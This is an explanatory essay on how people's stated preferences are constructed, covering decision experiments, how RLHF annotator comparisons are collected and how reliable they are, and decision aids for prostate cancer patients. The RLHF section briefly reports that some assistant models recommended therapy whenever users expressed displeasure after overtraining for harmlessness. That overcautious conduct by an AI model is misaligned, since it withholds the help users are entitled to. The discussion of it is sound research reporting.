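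The evidence on what helps is stronger. In one experiment, 295 MBA students each listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average, and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives.

| Second prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| No warning, "review your list" | 0.55 |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 |
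| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

So asking "Is there anything else?" will probably produce very little unless the asker also gives the person a reason to think the list is incomplete. The students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), which suggests that they weren't just padding their lists. But the warning had told them that the objectives people forget are just as important as the ones they remember, and this may have raised their ratings of the added objectives.

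Examples did not help in another experiment, in which some of the 158 MBA students saw four sample objectives before writing their own. After Bond and colleagues adjusted for the samples, these students listed about as many objectives as students who got no help. They later recognised 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the students without examples. Bond and colleagues suspect that examples fix people's attention on similar items. A clarifying question that offers three possible concerns, such as price, noise and size, could have the same effect.

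### Easy and hard choices

Remembering an objective doesn't tell a person how much of it to give up for something else. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested whether people learn this from experience. They chose a product that none of their 84 students had bought before: annoying noises, which varied in loudness, length and the points a listener earned towards payment. Each student began with 20 rounds of one kind of experience:

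- **Information:** reading descriptions of noises.
- **Trial:** reading the descriptions and hearing the noises.
- **Easy choices:** choosing between two noises that were identical except that one paid less, then hearing the chosen one.
- **Hard choices:** choosing between noises with a real trade-off, such as a quieter one for 0.15 points and a louder one for 0.40, then hearing the chosen one.

All the students then chose between every possible pair of ten new noises, 45 choices each, and heard each noise they chose. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each one. A choice counted as inconsistent if the student later gave more points to the noise they had rejected.

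Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices made preferences stable fastest, but their data support this only modestly. The total number of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly between groups in any planned comparison. Inconsistency fell over the 45 choices in three of the groups, for example from 35% to 21% in the trial group. It did not fall significantly among students who had begun with hard choices, as one would expect if they had already done most of their learning.

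The results on confidence are clearer. Students said how sure they were of each choice, and those who had begun with easy choices were much surer than those who had begun with hard ones. Students who had only heard the noises started out confident and became less so as they faced real trade-offs, while those who had only read descriptions started out unsure and gained confidence.

Practice that involves no trade-offs may therefore make people feel that they know what they want without teaching them much. A household that replaced an old boiler with one that was cheaper, quieter and more efficient has bought a heating system before, but it never had to decide what it would give up for a quieter one.

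In Hoeffler and Ariely's second study, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as computers and bicycles. Half chose between the two, and half only read about them. All of them then rated the importance of each attribute and gave a range of acceptable values around each rating. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The students were also answering for the average student rather than for themselves, so the study is weak evidence that one choice settles a person's own trade-off rates.

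### Learning, fatigue or anchoring

Many surveys ask each person to make a series of choices between described options. If the answers change along the way, the analyst has to decide which ones to trust. If people are learning how to make the trade-offs, the later answers are better. If they are getting tired, the earlier answers are better. If they are anchoring on a partly arbitrary early answer, the later answers are no more accurate than the first.

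| Explanation | Time per choice | Consistency of answers | Effect of changing the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Falls | Rises | Fades as the person learns |
| Fatigue | Falls | Usually falls | Little effect |
| Anchoring | Falls | Rises | Lasts to the end |

Hoeffler and Ariely's third study resembles such a survey. Thirty-nine students each made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. After every choice, they rated the importance of the attributes and gave a range around each rating. At the end, they rated all six ovens used in the study. As they made more choices, they answered faster and gave narrower ranges. The share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second.

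Someone who picked at random from three ovens would miss their highest-rated one about two-thirds of the time, so the students did only slightly better than chance in the first half. They improved in the second half, but about half their choices still conflicted with their ratings. Part of the conflict could come from the difference between choosing and rating.

Increasing speed and consistency count against fatigue as the main explanation, at least over 12 choices. They don't rule it out, because a tired person who always picks the cheapest oven is both quick and consistent. The results fit anchoring as well as they fit learning. The last few choices came soon before the final ratings, so they might have agreed better with those ratings simply because the students had less time to change their minds.

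A survey designer can separate these explanations by randomly varying the first question and repeating it at the end. If people who started with different questions end up with similar trade-off rates, they probably learned. If their rates still differ, the first question acted as an anchor. Hoeffler and Ariely randomly selected the ovens in each set, but they compared each student's choices only with that student's own final ratings. This comparison can't show whether students who saw different ovens first reached different conclusions.

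### How a comparison can change what it measures

In the additive value model, a person's weights influence the choice, but not the reverse. In a constraint-satisfaction model, the emerging choice also influences the person's opinion of the attributes.

Such a model is a network of units, one for each option and attribute. Each unit's activation represents how favourably the person currently regards that option or attribute. Units that support each other raise each other's activation, and rival units lower each other's. If liking a short commute makes a job more attractive, liking the job also makes the short commute seem more attractive. The activations adjust until they settle, usually with high levels for one option and its advantages and low levels for the other option and its advantages.

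Suppose a household with a k of 17 values a heat pump's saving of 600 euros a year at 10,200 euros. The heat pump costs 8,000 euros more to install and takes up a cupboard the household values at 2,000 euros, so it is ahead by only 200 euros. If the household starts to favour the heat pump, it might come to value future savings 10% more and the cupboard 10% less. Its k would then rise to 18.7, and the heat pump's lead would grow to 1,420 euros. If a remark by the installer makes the household favour the boiler instead, it might value future savings 10% less and the cupboard 10% more, which would lower k to 15.3 and put the boiler ahead by 1,020 euros. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how one household could end up with a clear preference for either system and report trade-off rates that justify it.

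Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for this pattern in 80 students choosing between two jobs. Before hearing about the jobs, the students rated how desirable various features were and how much weight they would give to commute, office, holidays and salary. They then read two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office but slightly below-average pay and little holiday time. The other paid $1,400 a year more and gave better holidays, but had a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. The researchers also placed one job, chosen at random, in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area.

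The location strongly affected the choice. When the job with the private office was in the lively area, 92% of students chose it, and when the better-paid job was there, 72% chose that one. After choosing, students rated the features of their chosen job more favourably than before, and those of the other job less favourably. The importance they gave to commute, office and holidays also shifted to support their choice, but the importance of salary did not. A model in which fixed weights determine the choice cannot explain these shifts, because a restaurant near work does not make a cubicle more pleasant.

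People might only have been justifying a decision they had already made. To test this, Simon and colleagues left out the location in a second experiment and told 80 other students to wait because a corporation might buy one of the companies. While they waited, the students rated the features again and only then said which job they were leaning towards. Among those who went on to choose the better-paid job, the ratings had already shifted in its favour, which shows that opinions can shift before a person commits to an option. Among those who chose the other job, the shift before the decision was too small to distinguish from chance.

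#### How long the shift lasts

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues followed students for longer. Twenty-eight students rated the job features before the choice, immediately after it and a week later. Their desirability ratings shifted to fit their choice, then returned to about where they had started. In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and rated the features again within about 15 minutes. By then the ratings had returned to their original level in three of the four groups of choosers.

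The importance ratings recovered less completely. In the first experiment, students lowered the importance of the things their chosen job was bad at from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8. A week later the average was only 4.75. With 28 students this may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every effect of a decision disappears.

Simon and colleagues note that the students' choices generally agreed with their initial ratings, and they describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences rather than reversing them. The experiments therefore show that a comparison can turn a slight leaning into a firm preference, but not that it can create a preference from nothing. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the shift. At the time of the decision, the questions named the company that offered each feature, so some students may have found a cubicle less objectionable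 because it came with a higher salary. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could explain why so many ratings moved in the predicted direction.

If an installer asks "Heat pump or gas boiler?" and then immediately asks "How important are running costs to you?", the second answer may support the first without being independent evidence for it. Asking about running costs before naming the systems, or waiting a week between the two questions, would be safer. Showing people the possible values in advance may also help. Carlson and Bond describe an experiment in which people distorted their opinions of the attributes to support the option they were leaning towards, unless they had seen the values beforehand.

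### Feeling sure without having a preference

Sela and Simonson, in *The feeling of preference*, tested whether people notice and say so when they have no basis for a preference. They told participants about "skimbles", an invented product with two meaningless attributes called atmority and predorsity. Participants chose among a skimble that scored high on atmority, one that scored high on predorsity, and one in the middle.

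In one study of 213 people, 85% chose the middle option, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about either attribute. Participants then explained their choice and picked the statement that best matched their explanation. In the control group, 31.4% picked a statement about having a "vague intuition" that their option was better or that one attribute mattered more, compared with 44.4% of people who had first written about a past decision based on their personal values.

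These percentages probably don't measure how often people imagine preferences, because participants had to choose a skimble and then one of five explanations, and "vague intuition" is a modest claim. Still, nearly a third of the control group reported some leaning about a product that doesn't exist. Writing about a past decision also made people slightly less likely to pick the middle skimble, but the effect was only marginally significant in both skimble studies. It was stronger when 87 students chose a real pen to keep. Of those who had written about a past decision, 41.9% took the middle pen, compared with 65.9% of the others.

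Sela and Simonson also changed how experienced people felt without teaching them anything. Before choosing between products such as grills and flashlights, 113 people reported how often they had made a similar choice. For some, the scale ran from "never" to "a few times", so a person who had chosen a few times was at the top. For others, it ran from "a few times" to "multiple times", which put such a person at the bottom. People chose the middle option less often when the scale made them feel experienced.

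A confident answer is poor evidence that a person has a settled preference. Students in Hoeffler and Ariely's study were most confident after practising on choices that required no trade-offs. Students in Simon and colleagues' study were highly confident in choices that a job's location had largely determined.

### Telling discovery from construction

When answers become steadier with experience, people may be discovering preferences they already had or constructing new ones. The students who listened to noises may have found out how much loudness bothered them, or they may have settled on a rule for trading loudness against points and kept using it.

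If people discover their preferences, those with similar tastes should end up with similar trade-off rates whichever choices they face first, whereas if they construct them, the early choices should have a lasting effect. The lasting anchors in Ariely and colleagues' experiment with unpleasant noises support construction, though they concern prices for a noise that nobody normally buys. The job experiments provide some evidence for discovery, because most of the desirability ratings returned to their original level. This suggests that students had fairly stable opinions about commutes and cubicles before they saw the offers, although some may also have remembered their earlier answers.

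Another test is whether answers predict what people do later, outside the study. Carlson and Bond describe research from 1980 in which high school students took a survey about colleges a year before they applied. Some students had first thought about what they wanted and made a practice choice, and their answers matched their later applications better than other students' answers matched theirs. This is good evidence that the preparation made the survey more useful. It doesn't show which account is right, because students might have discovered a lasting preference during the preparation or constructed one and kept it for a year.

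Tastes can also change through experience. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer drinkers, many of whom like light, sweet beers at first and come to prefer bitter ones. A beginner who dislikes bitterness may therefore be reporting a real preference that later changes.

Researchers could separate these possibilities for heating by lending heat pumps to two similar groups of households for a winter. One group would make its first trade-offs between warmth and running costs, and the other between cupboard space and running costs. Both would then face the same full set of trade-offs for a second winter. If the groups' average trade-off rates converged, that would support discovery, unless living with steady heat had given all the households the same new taste. A lasting difference would support construction, because the groups would differ only in which trade-offs they had made first.

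## Comparisons collected to train AI models

To train a chat assistant, a company usually pays workers, called annotators, to read a user's request and pick the better of two answers. Anthropic published about 169,000 of these comparisons with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

Unlike a household choosing a heating system, an annotator can see both options in full. But the annotator may not know whether an answer is correct, and may never have decided how much accuracy to give up for a friendlier tone.

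### From choices to a reward model

The company uses the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The logistic choice rule, σ, turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and training adjusts the scores to make this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The penalty is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Over many pairs, answers that resemble the chosen ones come to score higher. The company then trains its language model to write answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

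Ghafouri and colleagues find three assumptions in this procedure: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels (the recorded choices) recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Other researchers have already questioned the last assumption, since people with different values can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adds that the procedure treats preferences as if they didn't depend on how the company asks, so one judgment per pair seems enough. A company that never asks the same person about a pair twice can't find out whether their answer would have changed.

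The company's engineers can also end up setting trade-off rates. At one stage, Anthropic's models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. The balance between the two aims therefore depended on the mix of prompts as well as what annotators chose.

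### When the same person gives different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types: no attitude, constructed preference, genuine preference, and fault of the instrument, in which the person misreads or misuses the task. To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a person answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its two answers swapped, and when different items involve the same underlying value.

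They tried two of these checks on existing data sets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful various requests are. Neither consists of choices between two answers, so the results apply to comparisons only indirectly. Someone's use of a rating scale can drift without changing which answer they prefer.

In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases where one person gave similar items ratings at least 15 points apart. The answers were the same in only 65 of these cases. In the other 71, the person rated different answers differently, which need not be inconsistent. The researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and AI model, and classified them by hand.

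| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault of the instrument | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
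| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The table can't show how common each type is among all ratings, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ones. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like as "no attitude". But a person might rate the reply to "Hello" 100 one time because it is flawless and 10 another time because it doesn't help with anything. That would be the same kind of shift between standards that the researchers see in the Kanye West example. They acknowledge that a missing attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

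PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, which allowed a test of whether wording affects ratings. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

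Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. Missing knowledge could also explain it, since someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor may take "maximize reactor power output" for ordinary engineering. The results for an easier pair fit that explanation. When the requests concerned where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor pair.

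Consistency checks also don't reveal when annotators interpret a word differently, as long as each annotator keeps to one meaning. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Something like this may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people judged how similar two AI answers were. Individuals gave stable judgments when they saw a pair again later in reverse order, but agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

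#### The labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. Their measure of inconsistency uses no repeated items, so it does not show whether the removed annotators gave conflicting answers to the same item.

The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy. For each annotator, they took the variance of the ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio, so the filter removes half of them. To simulate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if at least three rated it above 50.

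A high ratio can mean that someone rates at random or that they notice differences between prompts. The researchers expected people to rate a request for the personal details recorded about pupils as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. If both prompts belong to the same theme, an annotator who rates them this way raises their variance, while someone who gives every prompt in the theme a 90 looks perfectly consistent.

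This could also explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency, but a blanket rule of caution would produce both low variance and high ratings, even if everyone's views were stable. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts whose label flips when only the more consistent half rates them, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The choice of annotators evidently affects the labels, but the flips don't show which labels are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

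### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, this was the answer they had rejected.

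Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. The method comes from psychologists who secretly swapped photographs of faces that people had chosen and found a similar result.

The justifications suggest that several things were going on. Raters sorted the justifications by which answer each one drew on. Most of the raters were AI models, and Wu says their work was manually verified.

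| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

People who described the answer they had really chosen had kept their preference, and they probably wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. People who praised the swapped answer are better evidence for Wu's view that annotators construct reasons afterwards. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" for a detail about its brightness, although that answer calls Lucifer a planet. But someone may have preferred one of two short texts and later forgotten which, and the vague praise fits any explanation.

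Some participants may have noticed a swap but said nothing out of politeness, and a paid worker who suspects a glitch has little reason to object. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person said it was not the answer they had selected. Across the whole study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. But asking people whether they noticed anything odd may lead them to believe they noticed more than they did.

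The 91% figure is not an error rate for training labels, because companies record the choice when the annotator clicks, and Wu made the swap after the click. The experiment shows that an annotator's justification is weak evidence that they remember their choice or had a firm reason for it. A researcher has to ask the annotator to choose again to find out whether the choice itself is stable.

### Asking for the choice again

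*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Most annotators don't get to judge answers to their own requests. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but there were so few judgments that this difference could be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

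A random-choice model in which everyone picks their favoured answer 80% of the time can account for the 68%, because people would then make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the result would also be 68% if people had fixed preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case every label carries some information, while in the second most carry none. Two judgments per pair can't distinguish these cases, and even under these simple assumptions it would take at least four.

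Ghafouri and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. They accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on, but point out that random-choice models don't distinguish such people from those with no preference. They estimate that a check that repeats 5% of 10,000 judgments, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Informing annotators or instructing them

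If annotators' choices don't fit the model a company uses to interpret them, the company can change the model or try to change the choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short routes through a grid-based driving game rather than chat answers. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one and reaching the destination added 50. The participants learned these values before comparing any routes.

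The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules. Under the "score so far" rule, the better route is the one that has earned more points. Under the "best play" rule, it is the one that stays closer to the best possible final score. For example, two routes might each take three moves, with the first collecting a coin and ending five moves from the destination, and the second ending three moves away. The first route is better under the "score so far" rule, with −2 points against −3, but the second is better under the "best play" rule, because the highest final score still possible is 44 rather than 43.

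The table shows how often choices agreed with each rule, without and with an attempt to influence people towards it.

| What the researchers did | "Score so far" | "Best play" |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant numbers beside each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
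| Only reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display had a large effect, although nobody told participants to use it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices by about 10 percentage points, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no measurable effect. The later experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants in the rewording experiment for poor understanding or inattention.

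These participants already knew what everything in the game was worth, so the display mainly saved them arithmetic. For the "best play" rule, that could correct a real error, because people find it hard to work out the best route in their heads. But error correction can't explain the results for both rules, because similar participants moved towards whichever rule the researchers had picked, and the rules can't both be correct where they disagree. After the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for "best play" and 4.2 for "score so far", yet three-quarters of the choices followed the taught rule in both groups.

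Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they prescribe a way of answering. They argue that they change only how people express their goals, so that the algorithm interprets the answers correctly. In most of their experiments, this helped the algorithm learn the game's real values, though teaching "score so far" led to poor results in one experiment.

The defence works in a game where everyone has the same goal and the researchers know what it is. A company collecting opinions on chat answers has no known, shared goal to rely on. It can tell annotators that an answer gets a date wrong and leave them to decide how much that matters. But if it tells them to prefer the more cautious answer, it decides the trade-off between caution and usefulness for them, and the reward model will then learn the company's trade-off rate from what look like the annotators' preferences.

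In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of collecting judgments in a study of 360 people. They argue that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design and then one of modelling.

### The case for using the labels

Many pairs of answers differ clearly in quality. An annotator doesn't need a settled theory of helpfulness to choose a correct recipe over an answer that trails off into nonsense. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and expect many such judgments to be based on stable preferences. Their criticism mainly concerns questions about values, such as political neutrality or emotional support.

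People also agree with each other more often than they would by chance. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between annotators on 300 pairs of answers was close to 80%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. A company can therefore get a repeatable measure of what people choose on average, even if individuals change their answers.

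That answer can still be wrong if annotators make the same mistake. If most of them confuse a confident tone with accuracy, both halves of the data will show the same preference for confidence. Agreement is also lower on some data, such as Anthropic's collection, where Wu's participants matched the existing labels only 56% of the time.

Wu also tested how random error affects a reward model by swapping some of the chosen and rejected labels in that collection before training. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller of two models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting choices, and with 30% swapped it lost 4.5 points. The losses are small because random swaps at these rates shrink a majority without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer an answer and 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, that answer is still marked as chosen in 62% of them.

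Wu considers this dangerous because the gap between the scores shrinks while accuracy on the usual test barely changes. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap in the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it in the larger one. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps. Annotators are probably also least reliable on close pairs. But that test exaggerates the problem because it reverses every label on those pairs, while a person who is guessing gets about half of them right.

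A company could replace people, whose choices are unstable, with AI judges, which are more consistent but can be poor at predicting what people prefer. In *TaP*, agreement between AI judges was above 90%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, an AI judge with access to users' personal information predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences, and it favoured the personalised answers much more often than they did. A reward model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. Even imperfect human choices therefore contained information about what people wanted that was missing from the AI judge's predictions.

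## Medical trials that inform patients before asking them

Annotators who compare chatbot answers rarely get help with facts they don't know or trade-offs they have never faced. Some patients get both kinds of help before they choose a treatment, and researchers have tested the effects of this help in more than 200 randomised trials.

### Surgery or monitoring for early prostate cancer

A man whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses. If his urologist asks "Which would you prefer?", he needs to know something like this:

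| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer within about 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Had erectile dysfunction after 6 years | 53% | 85% | 74% |

The cancer figures come from *Fifteen-year outcomes after monitoring, surgery, or radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (2023), which reports on a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to the three options. The erectile dysfunction figures come from *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, which also covers men who chose their own treatment.

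Few men in any group died of prostate cancer, and the differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. But the cancer spread in about twice as many of the men on monitoring as in the other groups. The medical news site Healio (2016) describes fear that the cancer will progress as a common reason for rejecting monitoring. That fear is reasonable, but a man who rejects monitoring because he thinks the cancer will probably kill him is mistaken.

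Even these figures may not apply to a man with confirmed low-risk cancer who starts monitoring now. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026) notes that more than a third of the men in the trial had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, and that their doctors lacked today's MRI-based assessment and monitored them mainly with blood tests.

He also needs a trade-off rate between length of life and side effects. King, Viney and colleagues (2012), in *Survival gains needed to offset persistent adverse treatment effects*, estimated such rates from the choices of 422 Australian men, most of whom had been diagnosed with prostate cancer three years earlier. Each man compared pairs of described health states, with different side effects and life expectancies, and chose one from each pair. The researchers left out treatment names so that preconceptions about the treatments would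 not affect the answers.

On average, the men's choices implied that they would need 27.7 extra months of life to make up for severe urinary leakage, but 4.0 months for severe erectile dysfunction. In the wider study, 18% of men who had surgery reported severe leakage three years after diagnosis. If a man takes 18% as his own risk and assumes he would have no leakage otherwise, surgery would have to add about five months to his life (18% of 27.7) to justify that risk alone. This calculation leaves out the lower chance of the cancer spreading after surgery. It also relies on an average, and men differ widely, so the number of months he would need could be much higher or lower than 27.7, and he may never have thought about it.

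### Inside a decision aid

*Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions* (2009), an editorial in a medical journal, cites the view that patients should share in a decision only if they can understand its trade-offs. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website meant to make this possible. It sets out the decision, describes the options and helps people work out what matters most to them.

Lamers, Cuypers and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in treatment choices between prostate cancer patients using a decision aid*, tested a Dutch website for men with early prostate cancer. A man uses it in four steps:

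1. His urologist tells him which treatments are suitable for him.
2. He reads about the disease and about each treatment, including its success and complication rates.
3. If monitoring is suitable, he compares it with active treatment. He sees pairs of opposing statements and marks which one he leans towards and how strongly.
4. He compares surgery with radiotherapy in the same way.

The third step pairs the statement "If treatment might be unnecessary, I would rather wait" with a preference for treatment even so. Each pair in this step is a direct comparison question about a single consideration, so it is easier to answer than "surgery or monitoring?" But this pair leaves out how likely treatment is to be unnecessary. In the British trial, about a quarter of the men on monitoring were still alive without any treatment for the cancer at the end of the follow-up. A man who would wait if that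 figure were 80% might not wait if it were 5%, so a trade-off rate can't be inferred from his answer.

Exercises like these are values clarification methods, which help people work out what matters to them in a particular medical decision. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 kinds. The simplest ask people to tick pros and cons, or to rate or rank attributes. In a time trade-off, a form of matching, people state how many years of life in full health they would give up to avoid living with a certain condition. In multicriteria decision analysis, they say how much each attribute matters, and a program calculates which option best fits their answers.

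Suppose surgery is better at preventing the cancer from spreading, and monitoring is better at avoiding leakage and erectile dysfunction. One man gives these three differences 60, 25 and 15 points, so surgery scores 60 and monitoring 40. Another gives them 40, 35 and 25 points, so surgery scores 40 and monitoring 60. The totals favour different treatments, but a ranking exercise would not show this because both men put the attributes in the same order.

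Ratings can be even less informative. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 patients in family practices rated the importance of various aims for care near the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable, and the ratings of some aims were almost unrelated to the treatment people said they wanted. The researchers concluded that patients don't recognise that these aims can conflict. That may be true of some patients, but one who badly wants both could sensibly give both a 10, because the scale doesn't measure how much of one they would give up for the other.

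### What 209 trials found

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined the results of decision aid trials several times. The latest edition of its review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

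| Outcome | Result with an aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
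| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

Feeling uninformed and feeling unclear about one's values are two parts of decisional conflict, the discomfort of being unsure what to choose.

The results on knowledge and risk confirm that people asked to choose a treatment often lack facts that a short aid could have given them. It is harder to tell how much the aids improve knowledge, because many researchers write their own tests. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* examined 86 studies and found that 36 of the 59 knowledge tests were created for the study that used them. People who have just read an aid have an advantage on a test that covers the same points.

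#### Better knowledge and the same choice

A man may want surgery before he reads the decision aid and still want it afterwards, with a better idea of the risks. A gain in knowledge therefore doesn't show that his earlier preference was wrong.

Decision aids affect what people choose less, and less consistently, than what they know. In the previous edition of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that people with an aid were 0.86 times as likely to choose major elective surgery, though the range of uncertainty just reached no effect. They were 0.88 times as likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. People with diabetes were 1.65 times as likely to start a new medicine, but that figure comes from only four trials with 447 people. Aids made no difference to choices about most other tests and screening.

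Even the result for prostate screening is uncertain, because *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found that decision aids had no significant effect on whether men had the test. For breast cancer, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) found that decision aids more than tripled the odds of better knowledge but had no significant effect on how many people went for screening.

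Many people could change their minds without changing the total. If ten men decide against a test after reading an aid and ten others decide to have it, the same number choose the test as before. Witteman and colleagues describe a similar case, a trial in which a values exercise reduced prostate screening among white men and increased it among African American men. To learn how often information changes a preference, researchers would have to ask each person before and after they receive it.

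Another trial in their review, of 894 women choosing between treatments for unusually heavy periods, separated the effect of information from that of help with values. Information alone did not affect their choices, but fewer women had the more invasive treatment when they also discussed what mattered to them. This suggests that some of them needed help with the trade-off more than facts, as the construction account would predict. But the discussion could also have pushed them towards a milder treatment.

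### Do the exercises improve choices?

To isolate the effect of the exercises, Witteman and colleagues collected randomised trials of 43 values clarification methods. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (uncertainty range 2 to 6) in the trials that measured this. They also slightly reduced decisional conflict.

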